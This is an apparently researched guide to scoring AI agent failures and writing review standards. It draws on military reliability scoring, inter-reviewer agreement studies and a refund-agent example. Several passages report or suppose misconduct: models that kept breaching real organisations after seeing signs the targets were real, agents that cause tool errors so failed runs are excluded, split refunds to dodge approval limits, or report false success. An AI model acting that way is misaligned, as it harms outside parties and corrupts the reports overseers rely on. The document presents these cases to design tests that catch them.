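Under *MIL-C-45975B(AR)*, a malfunction counts as a failure only if the crew can't fix it within five minutes and it also stops the cannon from working properly or creates a serious hazard. A dangerous fault that the crew can fix in four minutes is therefore not a reliability failure. That may be reasonable for measuring whether the cannon stays available, but such faults need a separate safety assessment.

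Users can ask for exclusions too. At a scoring conference in November 1973, the Army's training command wanted crews to replace certain breech parts when they wore out rather than on a schedule, and wanted these replacements not to count as failures. The exclusion in *MIL-C-45975B(AR)* improves the cannon's measured reliability without changing the cannon, but anyone who reads the specification can see the exclusion and decide whether to accept it.

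### Severity and responsibility

Avery and colleagues distinguish operational mission failures, which abort a mission, from essential function failures and minor failures. A leak of a vehicle's brake fluid is an essential function failure, while a brake lock-up is an operational mission failure. Scorers can also rule an event "No Test". Every operational mission failure is also an essential function failure, so adding the totals would count some incidents twice.

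A shop could treat a wrong payment as an aborted mission, a correct refund that needed help from staff as an essential function failure, and a clumsy message as a minor failure. "No Test" would cover runs that didn't present the intended task, whether they passed or failed.

A failure's severity doesn't determine who or what is responsible for it. In an example from the US Army's procedure, two vehicles have two mission failures between them, one caused by hardware and the other by maintenance staff. The Army's developmental tests typically leave the maintenance failure out of the reliability calculation and report it separately. DOT&E counts failures that crews or government equipment cause, because the system is unavailable either way. In this example, counting both failures would halve the average distance between mission failures.

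Both approaches are defensible. An engineer who wants to improve the vehicle needs to know which failures come from the design, while a commander needs to know whether the vehicle will arrive.

DOT&E also warns against "situational scoring", where scorers excuse a failure because of when it happened. If a drone completes its surveillance and crashes on the way home, the crash still counts as a failure. Likewise, if a support agent pays the correct refund and then deletes the customer's record, the deletion should count as a failure.

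### Disputes over the F-35

In June 2013, during testing of the F-35 fighter, the people running the programme began to classify failures of nut plates, which hold the bolts for removable panels, as "induced" by maintenance rather than "inherent" in the design. This removed one of the aircraft's most common failures from a key reliability measure, according to a DOT&E report reproduced by the blog Best Fighter for Canada (2015). Defense-Aerospace's *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results* notes that the measure rose immediately without any improvement to the aircraft.

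The new category may have been right for some of these failures, because a mechanic can loosen a nut plate by overtightening its bolt. But if many mechanics break the same bond during ordinary work, the bond is probably too weak. Even when a change is justified, the old and new figures can't be compared unless someone rescores the earlier failures under the new rule.

According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, DOT&E also complained that the programme office dropped failures of parts it planned to replace with redesigned versions, and rescored a series of unsuccessful fixes as a single repair. POGO reports that in later operational trials, testers declared some trials invalid, and sometimes flew them again, because too few aircraft were flyable. Excluding such trials is particularly hard to justify in a reliability test, because the aircraft's unreliability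 may be the reason they were invalid.

DOT&E has required independent scoring since 2012 and treats the scoring document only as guidance. This limits a programme's influence over its own score, but it also means that people can agree on the document and still disagree about the result.

Scoring rules have not guaranteed reliable equipment either. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reports that, between 2006 and 2011, often as many as half of defence systems missed their required reliability in operational tests. The US Defense Department's director of operational test and evaluation had named poorly defined reliability requirements as one of several causes.

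### The double refund

The shop can apply the cannon procedure to the double refund. At step 1, the tester saves the transcript, the payment tool's log and the refund ledger. Steps 2, 5 and 6 concern maintenance and inspection, so they don't apply.

Under step 3, a failure doesn't count against a cannon if the crew caused it by ignoring the manual. The agent is both the equipment and the crew, so if it ignores the payment tool's instruction to check the ledger before trying again, the failure counts against it. Only a mistake by the shop's staff or the tester could excuse the agent here.

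Under step 4, the tester has to decide whether the timeout was realistic. If the shop's payment tool times out once in every 200 payments, an agent that works there has to cope with timeouts. If the tool timed out only because the tester had overloaded the server, the shop might exclude the run, along with every other run on that server.

How step 7 is counted depends on what the shop is testing. If the payment tool is part of the system under test, the timeout could be the primary failure and the second refund its consequence, so they would count as one failure. If only the agent is under test, the timeout doesn't count against it, so the second refund can't be secondary to the timeout.

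Paying the customer an extra $140 clearly fails step 8. At step 9, the failure doesn't count against the agent if it notices the duplicate and cancels it within five minutes, using its own tools and authority. A shop should probably replace the five-minute limit with another, such as before the money reaches the customer, since a quick repair is no use once the effect has reached someone outside the shop.

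The procedure still doesn't establish whether the agent could have done better. *DeFA* (2026) is a method for tracing an agent's failure to a particular step. It uses a language model to judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at that step, and whether taking it would have turned the failure into a success. The answer for the double refund depends on what the agent could find out after the timeout.

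| Situation after the timeout | Feasible alternative | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger shows the first payment | Check the ledger | Agent |
| The ledger is down, but staff are available | Hand the case over | Agent |
| The ledger wrongly shows no payment | None within the agent's instructions | Payment tool |
| The tool's manual guarantees that a repeated request pays only once | None within the agent's instructions | Payment tool |

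The shop loses $140 in all four situations, so all four count toward the failure rate of the whole system, but only the first two count toward the agent's own failure rate. The tester should report both rates, because a buyer needs the system's and a developer needs the agent's.

### Failure labels and their limits

The best-known taxonomy of agent failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 run records from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes. The modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the task. A language model labelled the records, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 for its agreement with human experts.

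If accuracy here means raw agreement, the two figures imply that chance would have produced about 74% agreement. This would make sense if most failure modes are absent from most runs. A kappa of 0.77 is still higher than most kappas from the medical reviews, but it measures agreement on which modes a run contains, not on who is responsible.

A run can contain a failure mode and still succeed. For example, an agent that repeats a payment without checking the ledger still gets the right result if the first payment failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to label runs by three models. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves faulty work, appeared in 66%, 83% and 94% of the models' failed runs, but also in 14%, 43% and 50% of their successful ones. A tester who labels only failures, as *Ask Your Advisor* did, can't tell how often the same behaviour occurs without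 causing failure.

The labels are more useful for finding causes that lie outside any single agent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded better models won't eliminate all of these failures, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail. If the shop's payment tool correctly reports a timeout and the agent correctly follows an instruction to retry after every timeout, any resulting failure is the fault of whoever wrote the instruction. The charging rule therefore needs a category for system design.

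Finding the decisive step is harder, partly because researchers define it differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent makes the second payment, and another is supposed to check the ledger and cancel any duplicates before closing the case. The failure counts against the agent that paid under the first definition, but against the agent that closed the case under the second, because the shop could have recovered the money until the case was closed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that several steps in one run may qualify as decisive.

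Automatic attribution of failures still needs human judgement. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models given the same inputs and failure definitions disagreed about the detailed cause of failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even leading models were poor at finding the responsible step in Who&When, a benchmark for this task. Deciding whether a failure counts against the agent usually requires knowing only the responsible party, not the detailed cause or exact step, but the shop should still have people check a sample of the models' answers.

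### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had to explain why their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, said the breaches were all one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Meta and OpenAI attributed their cases to a misconfiguration that gave the models internet access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

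Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes breaches of three organisations. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says it found the breaches in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Anthropic's instructions had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular left them with access. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

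The misconfiguration explains how the models reached those systems, but not everything they did there. According to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (The Blaze, 2026), Anthropic found that in all four runs against one organisation, the model eventually saw evidence that the system was real and carried on. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three Claude models involved behaved differently once such evidence emerged.

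A charging rule like the cannon's would probably have excluded these runs from the models' scores on the hacking exercise, because the conditions weren't the intended ones. A rule about authorised scope would have needed a separate verdict. Until a model had evidence that its target was real, it had little reason to doubt its instructions, so the failure up to that point counts against the people who set up the test. After that, the model could have stopped and reported the problem, so continuing counts against the model. Under DOT&E's approach, both parts would count as failures of the whole arrangement, because the organisations were breached either way.

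The strength of the evidence could still be disputed, and a scoring conference could settle that. But the cannon's conference has only a user, a developer and a tester. In these incidents, the developers and the test firm both had an interest in the answer, and a conference with that membership would have excluded the organisations that the models attacked. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. A conference on such incidents therefore needs independent members with access to the records.

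Misconfiguration also becomes a weaker excuse each time it recurs. Tim Hudson, the president of OpenSSL, told Infosecurity Magazine that these were no longer isolated incidents. If networks are often left open by mistake, that is a realistic condition an agent has to handle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case where the excuse wasn't available, because Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design when it took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by AISI.

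### Where the comparison with equipment fails

Two typical failure modes are enough for the cannon specification: the breechblock won't open or close, or the gun won't fire. A support agent's job is much broader and includes dealing with other people's mistakes. A vague request or a broken tool may count as an outside disturbance for a machine, but the shop wants an agent to ask a question or find another route. Exclusions should therefore be narrower for agents than for equipment.

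A crew will also notice when a gun doesn't fire, but the agent that pays twice may report success, and there will be no error message to show otherwise. Scoring starts only after someone notices an incident, which is another reason to read a sample of the runs that appear successful.

The most important difference is that an agent, unlike a cannon, can adapt its behaviour during a test to the rule for excluding failures. Equipment makers also adapt to such rules, and the National Research Council cites recommended contract terms that require them to design for the agreed failure definition. An agent that knows its tester excludes runs with tool errors could make a tool call time out whenever a task is going badly. Training could encourage the same habit without any deliberate plan, if developers reward successes and discard runs with tool errors. An agent with a true pass rate of 80% that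 turned half its failures into excluded runs would score 89%.

A tester can make it harder for an agent to raise its pass rate through excluded runs by counting any tool error the agent helped cause as a failure. The tester should also publish the number of excluded runs next to the pass rate, and investigate if a new version of the agent has more exclusions on the same tasks.

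## Writing a standard and testing it on reviewers

By now the shop has settled which refunds need a manager, whether to judge the decision or its result, and which failures count against the agent. Most of this is known only to the people who settled it. A written decision standard should let someone who wasn't there reach the same verdicts. The shop can test this by giving the standard to such people, along with some runs to judge.

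### From first cases to a fixed version

The shop should collect real runs before it writes detailed clauses. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by instructors who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, warns that reviewers who start with a detailed rubric (a list of items to judge separately) can overlook problems outside it. It recommends reading about 100 varied transcripts and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. Reviewers should read at least the first 30 without suggestions from an AI agent. The shop should also add cases just above and below each limit, such as refunds of $99 and $101, because ordinary cases rarely expose gaps in the standard. Almost any wording gives the right verdict on them.

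Two experts then judge every case separately, using only the draft and the record of the run. Anthropic's test is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict, and this step applies that test to the standard itself. Neither expert should have written the draft, because its author knows what the words were supposed to mean. Each expert writes down a verdict and the clause that decided it.

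Anthropic also asks whether the experts could pass the task themselves. A member of staff could handle the coat refund by hand to give the shop a reference solution, meaning a run that should pass. If that run fails, the standard may be impossible to meet. For example, the draft might require both a refund within ten minutes and an approval that usually takes an hour.

hamel.dev prefers to have a single expert decide what counts as good work. That is a sensible way to settle what the shop wants, but one person's verdicts can't show whether the text conveys it to anyone else. The shop can have one owner who decides what the standard means and two other people who test the wording.

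When the two experts reach different verdicts, they compare the clauses they relied on. If one of them made a slip, they only need to look at the case again, and if a fact was missing, the case record needs to include it. If both relied on the same clause but read it differently, the clause has to be reworded. If they relied on different clauses, the standard needs an order of priority, and if neither found a clause that applied, the standard has a gap.

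The tester should calculate agreement from the verdicts the experts gave before they discussed them. In *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for reviewing 4,000 English hospital records, Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2017) told reviewers not to discuss records with each other, citing earlier research in which discussion did not improve reliability. Two people who talk may well agree on a verdict that another pair would not have reached.

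The owner then chooses the reading the shop wants and changes as few words as possible. The next test needs new cases and preferably new reviewers, because the first two experts now know how the shop interprets a thumbs-up and would agree about it even if the new clause were unclear. In *How Evals and Prompts Shape Agent Behavior*, a talk about their work on AI models for YouTube Ads, Bhateja and Bump (2026) advise using a reserved set of test cases sparingly and refreshing it with cases from actual use.

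Once reviewers agree often enough, the shop gives the text a version number and stops editing it during tests. It should also record why each clause changed. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislatures leave such records, which help courts interpret a law later. The principles that some developers use to train AI models have no such record.

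When the shop later changes the standard, it should re-grade its old transcripts under the new version. Suppose the agent passes 82% of runs in March under version 1 and 88% of runs in June under version 2. If the March transcripts score 87% under version 2, five of the six points of improvement come from the new wording. To save work, the shop can re-grade only the runs that the changed clause affects, plus a random sample of the others to check for wider effects.

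### Two physicians and 178 emergency visits

Dharmar, Marcin and colleagues (2007), in *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, tested a short standard on reviewers but did not then rewrite it. They wanted to measure the quality of emergency care for seriously ill children at four rural hospitals in California. Their five-item form, adapted from RAND Corporation review forms, has four items on the stages of care and one on overall quality.

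Two specialists in paediatric emergency medicine rated each item for 178 visits, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 7 (extremely appropriate). They didn't know the hospital, the treating physician or each other's ratings. A rating of 5 or more counted as acceptable. The paper doesn't report kappa, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

| Item | Acceptable, reviewer 1 | Acceptable, reviewer 2 | Agreement | Kappa |
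|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 91.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% | 0.31 |
| Diagnosis | 82.6% | 89.3% | 79.8% | 0.17 |
| Treatment plan | 65.7% | 70.8% | 70.2% | 0.31 |
| Discharge, transfer and follow-up | 82.0% | 93.8% | 83.7% | 0.26 |
| Overall quality | 76.4% | 79.2% | 75.3% | 0.29 |

The kappas are low despite agreement of 70% to 85% because both reviewers accepted most of the care and would often have agreed by chance. The reviewers also used the scale differently. For discharge, transfer and follow-up, one gave the top rating to 10 visits and the other to 64.

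The reviewers agreed more closely on the total of the five ratings than on any single rating, with a rank correlation of 0.46 for the total and 0.24 to 0.39 for single ratings. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between visits, was 0.48 for one reviewer's total and 0.65 for the average of two reviewers' totals. By the usual formula, averaging four would raise it to about 0.79.

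Dharmar and colleagues gave the reviewers no scoring instructions or practice cases because they didn't want to raise agreement artificially. They were comparing groups of patients, and a strict reviewer who sees every group lowers all the scores alike, which doesn't affect the comparison. But a stricter reviewer does lower a pass rate, so a shop that wants to measure one has to tell reviewers what counts as a pass.

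The researchers also checked the scores against independent evidence. Pharmacists found medication errors in the care of 34 of the 129 children who received medication. Those children's care scored lower on average, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

### Pass or fail, or a scale

hamel.dev recommends pass-or-fail verdicts, arguing that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle values to avoid hard decisions. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, seems to support this. It measures agreement between people and language model graders by macro F1, which averages the agreement on each grade, such as agreement on passes and agreement on failures. The score was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

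Much of that gap could come from the number of grades alone. If the grades were equally common, graders who guessed would score about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three, a 17-point difference with no change in skill. The comparison therefore gives little support to the paper's conclusion that partial credit adds only ambiguity.

In *Autorubric* (2026), a language model using four graded criteria chose the expected grade only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one step of it 85% to 93% of the time. *Autorubric* cautions that its results don't support using pass-or-fail criteria by default in every case, because its graded and pass-or-fail criteria covered different subjects.

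The choice of scale can matter too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had 12 graduate students and several language models score 150 items on three scales, and the models agreed most with the students on the 0-to-5 scale. Everyone could give fractional scores, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers and has little bearing on pass-or-fail verdicts.

A team that wants a pass rate needs a cut-off whichever form of grading it chooses, and reviewers will disagree about runs near that cut-off. The team may as well write it into the standard and ask reviewers for a pass or a fail. Anthropic rightly points out that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer before failing has done better than one that fails immediately. Reviewers can record this progress by marking each item separately, without changing the overall verdict.

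### One verdict or several items

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, had experienced professionals rank unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations by overall judgement. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Two people who guessed would agree about half the time if ties were rare.

Each comparison took over an hour, and every task had already gone through at least three human reviews. But the reviews didn't specify what the graders should value, and the graders often considered style and appearance as well as correctness. A ranking also can't be used to calculate a pass rate, because the better of two refund decisions may still be wrong.

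Splitting the judgement into items doesn't necessarily make graders agree more. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that listing sub-criteria slightly lowered Krippendorff's alpha among language model graders, from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval, a set of text summaries, and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. How concrete the items are probably matters more. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language models agreed with experts 78% to 84% of the time on a criterion about meeting the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on one about clear execution.

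Even concrete items need a rule for partial fulfilment. In the same paper, the models confirmed 89% to 98% of the violations that experts found, but were stricter than the experts overall, probably because they judged partial fulfilment differently. If the shop's agent must explain a refund, the standard should specify whether an explanation that omits the payment date is enough.

The best reason to divide a standard into items is that reviewers can see what went wrong. Bhateja and Bump ask separately whether an advertisement is accurate, whether it is safe for the brand, and whether it is what the agent was supposed to produce, because an advertisement can be safe for the brand and still be inaccurate. Anthropic suggests using a separate language model grader for each item.

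### Examples, "cannot tell" and ordered questions

Support for worked examples comes mostly from experience. Bhateja and Bump say that raters kept returning with cases on which their own team disagreed, so they advise giving raters a guide with clear examples. The most useful examples probably come in pairs that differ in a single fact. For instance, a manager might give a thumbs-up to "Order 5512, refund $140?" in the first example and to "A customer wants to return a coat" in the second. The pair shows readers that the message must contain the order and the amount.

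A "cannot tell" verdict lets reviewers avoid guessing. Anthropic recommends letting language model graders return "Unknown" when they lack information, so that they don't invent an answer. But Bhateja and Bump warn that unclear expectations can leave many cases marked unknown, which weakens the evidence for launching a product. The standard should therefore limit when reviewers may use this verdict.

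Ordered questions, like those for the Army's cannon, make disagreements easier to trace. If each reviewer records the question that decided the verdict, the tester knows which clause to examine. The list should be short, because small disagreements on separate questions add up.

### What rewording can achieve

To measure how much a small change in wording matters, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models and had five language models judge whether conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

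They then rewrote five rules that caused particular disagreement. To simulate different readers, they told one language model to apply each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading it narrowly or according to its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the readers say that a conversation complies, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

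Entropy is 0 if all the readers agree, 1 if they split evenly, and about 0.41 if one of the 12 dissents. On 5,000 new conversations, the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413. When the researchers changed it to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033. The averages for the other four rules fell from between 0.265 and 0.345 to between 0.016 and 0.096.

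Some of this improvement may come from making the rules less demanding. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. A pasta recipe arguably breaks the original rule, because it doesn't discourage torture, but it clearly satisfies the new one. However, a neutral description of a torture method might also break the original rule and satisfy the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intent.

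They also left some rules unchanged and told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. This usually reduced disagreement, although the best method depended on the rule. A shop can do something similar by stating the purpose of its standard and telling reviewers when to rely on that purpose.

Rewording won't remove every disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians decided whether an answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they passed 77% of the items and most cases had two reviewers, guessing at the same rate would have produced disagreement in about 35% of cases. This implies a kappa a little under 0.4.

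Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Which criterion they were applying explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where a separate panel had found no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same rate as where the panel had found none.

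Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so the researchers couldn't separate inconsistency within one physician from differences between physicians. They also compared existing criteria, so they couldn't measure how much rewriting a poor one would help. Still, the shop should check that reviewers have the whole record before blaming the wording.

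### Precise rules and general standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix the answer in advance, and standards, which state an aim and leave the answer to whoever applies them. "Ask a manager about any item above $100" is a rule, and "ask a manager about unusually large refunds" is a standard in this sense. The shop's document can contain both.

He and colleagues describe this as a legitimate trade-off. Precise rules adapt poorly to unforeseen situations, while broad standards are harder to interpret and enforce. The right balance depends largely on the safeguards against misreading, such as courts of appeal. An agent that handles thousands of requests with nobody to ask has few such safeguards, which favours precise rules for its ordinary work.

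Whether a clause is worth writing also depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose the shop needs four hours to write and test a clause about thumbs-ups, and without it two reviewers each spend 15 extra minutes on each case that involves one. The clause saves time after eight cases. In the coat test, the question came up in 12 runs in 100, so the clause is worth writing. A clause about refunds to the heirs of a dead customer may never save as much time as it takes to write and test, and a statement of purpose is enough there.

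Precise rules also give some odd verdicts near their limits. A $101 refund needs approval and a $99 refund doesn't, although the $2 difference hardly matters to the shop. The shop has to accept some of these verdicts in return for predictability. Where an error would be expensive, it can add a general clause, such as requiring the agent to ask a manager about any request that looks fraudulent.

### What written criteria miss

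Written criteria can raise agreement among reviewers without making their verdicts better. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this in a preregistered experiment in which researchers clarified rubrics without using human verdicts. On the summaries, this raised agreement among language model graders by at least 0.05, the threshold the researchers had set, and worked better than adding random clauses. But the graders' agreement with human experts didn't change detectably. On HealthBench, the clarified rubric had no detectable effect on agreement among the graders. The shop should therefore check that verdicts under each new version of the standard match the owner's, as well as checking that reviewers agree with each other.

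A checklist can also distract reviewers from faults that nobody listed. hamel.dev describes an agent that follows company policy by handing refunds to a person, but does so in a way that frustrates customers. To catch such faults, the shop can ask reviewers to write down anything that seems wrong before they open the checklist. It can also give a random sample of passed runs to an experienced employee who hasn't seen the standard. If that employee objects to 5 of 100 runs and 3 of the objections have the same cause, the next version of the standard probably needs a clause that covers it.

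A more serious objection is that an agent can game a precise rule. If it knows the refund limit, for example, it can split a large refund into smaller ones that stay below the limit. The shop should still publish the rules to the agent, since an honest agent needs them to do its job, but keep the test cases secret. Leaving the criteria unwritten doesn't prevent gaming, because an agent can learn to write explanations that reviewers like.

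These objections are good reasons to add open-ended review to a written standard, but not to replace the standard. Without it, the shop couldn't tell whether its results changed because the agent changed or because the reviewer did.

### A standard for the refund agent

The following standard fits on a page. The shop would still have to test it on reviewers.

**Refund decisions, version 1.0**

**Purpose.** The shop returns money to customers who are entitled to it, and a manager decides on any item above $100.

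The reviewer judges one run, from the customer's first message until the agent closes the case or hands it to staff. The reviewer uses the transcript, the order record, the refund ledger and the customer database before and after the run, and answers questions 1 to 4 before reading what happened after the agent's decision.

| | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did a tester's mistake, or a fault that doesn't occur in the live shop, change the task? | If yes, exclude the run, even if the agent succeeded |
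| 2 | Did the agent read the order record, including warehouse notes, before deciding? | If no, fail |
| 3 | Did the agent correctly judge whether the customer was entitled to a refund? The item must be unused, and the request must arrive no more than 30 days after purchase. | If no, fail |
| 4 | If the agent paid for an item above $100, had a manager approved it? "Yes", "approved" or a thumbs-up counts if it answers a message with the order number and amount. Silence and automatic replies don't count. Splitting the payment doesn't change the limit. | If no, fail |
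| 5 | Was the result right? An entitled customer receives the full price once, by the original payment method, or store credit on request. If the customer isn't entitled or the manager refuses, the agent pays nothing and explains why. If a necessary fact is missing or no manager answers within an hour, the agent hands the case to staff. It hands over no other cases. | If no, fail |
| 6 | Did the agent change or send anything that the task didn't require, or give anyone false information about the case? | If yes, fail |
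| 7 | Did the run get through every question without a failure? | If yes, pass |

**Corrected mistakes.** If the agent reverses a mistake before it affects anyone outside the shop and before any money leaves the shop, reviewers leave the mistake out of the verdict and count it separately.

**Conflicts.** Legal duties and promises to customers and sellers come first, then shop policy, then the customer's wishes.

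The reviewer gives the verdict **"cannot tell"** if the decision doesn't clearly fail any question but at least one question remains open. The reviewer also records whether a fact or a rule is missing.

**Quality.** Score the explanation to the customer from 0 to 2. This score doesn't affect the verdict.

Question 2 is about a step toward a correct refund, so the shop should keep the question only if agents that skip the record make more wrong payments. Under question 4, the 12 thumbs-up runs from the coat test pass if the agent's messages contained the order number and the amount.

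Suppose a customer returns two unused $60 scarves from one order after a week, and the agent refunds $120 without asking. The run passes because question 4 applies only to individual items above $100. A manager who expected to see every payment above $100 may be unhappy with this verdict. The shop can change the limit in the next version, but reviewers shouldn't fail the run under this one.

The clause on corrected mistakes applies to the earlier example in which the agent paid for the coat without approval, cancelled the payment and paid again with approval. If no money had left the shop before the cancellation, the run passes and the shop counts one mistake. A shop that considers any unapproved payment too dangerous could exclude question 4 from that clause.

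In the third case, a customer asks to return a $140 coat on day 31. The agent tells the manager the amount and that the deadline has passed, the manager reacts with a thumbs-up, and the agent pays the refund. One reviewer fails the run under question 5, because the customer wasn't entitled to a refund. Another would pass it, because the stated purpose leaves decisions above $100 to a manager. The standard has no rule on whether a manager may waive the deadline, so the correct verdict is "cannot tell", with a note that a rule is missing. If the owner decides that managers may waive it, version 1.1 should include that rule, and the shop should re-grade its stored runs that involve late requests.

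### How many decisions to review twice

If two reviewers agree on 45 of 50 decisions, their agreement is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Their true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about one decision in 25 to one in five. The interval narrows slowly as the number of decisions grows.

| Decisions reviewed twice | 95% interval around 90% agreement |
|---|---|
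| 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 | 87% to 92% |

Fifty decisions are enough to find the worst gaps in a draft. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 80% to 90% after a rewrite, the shop needs about 200 new decisions for each version. At Dharmar and colleagues' pace of 15 minutes a decision, two reviewers would spend a total of 100 hours on each set of 200.

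The sample also has to contain enough failures. If the agent fails 5% of the time, a random sample of 50 decisions will contain 2.5 failures on average, and about one such sample in 13 will contain none. For testing a language model grader, hamel.dev suggests 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in the final set.

Adding failures and borderline cases makes the sample harder than live work, so the tester has to weight the results. Suppose reviewers agree on 98% of clear cases and 80% of borderline ones. If half the sample is borderline, raw agreement is 89%. If only a tenth of live cases are borderline, agreement in live work will be about 96%.

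With many reviewers, the shop should also look for unusually strict or lenient ones. Bion and colleagues planned to have 80 reviewers judge 60 records each, with 800 of the 4,000 records each going to two reviewers. They would compare the reviewers' ratings after the first ten records to spot early anyone whose ratings were far from the rest.

### What to publish beside the figure

A reliability figure needs the criterion's text and version number beside it. The tester should also publish the share of contested cases, the clause each one depends on, and the pass rate under each reading. Suppose the shop's agent passes 430 of 500 scored runs and fails 50. The other 20 are late refunds that a manager approved.

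| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Refund decisions, version 1.0, with the full text |
| Runs | 500 counted and 12 excluded under question 1 |
| Contested cases | 20 (4%), all late refunds that a manager approved |
| Pass rate if managers may not waive the deadline | 86% (95% interval 83% to 89%) |
| Pass rate if managers may waive it | 90% (95% interval 87% to 92%) |
| Double review of 200 random runs | Both reviewers pass 165 and fail 15; only the first passes 12; only the second passes 8 |

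Based on the last row, the reviewers agreed on 90% of the runs, but agreement on failures was only 60%. If the shop cares about repeated success, it should also publish pass^k under both readings.

Two unresolved clauses could produce four combinations of readings. The tester can then publish the lowest and highest pass rates and provide the full set on request. A buyer whose own managers can't waive deadlines should use the 86%, whichever reading the seller prefers.
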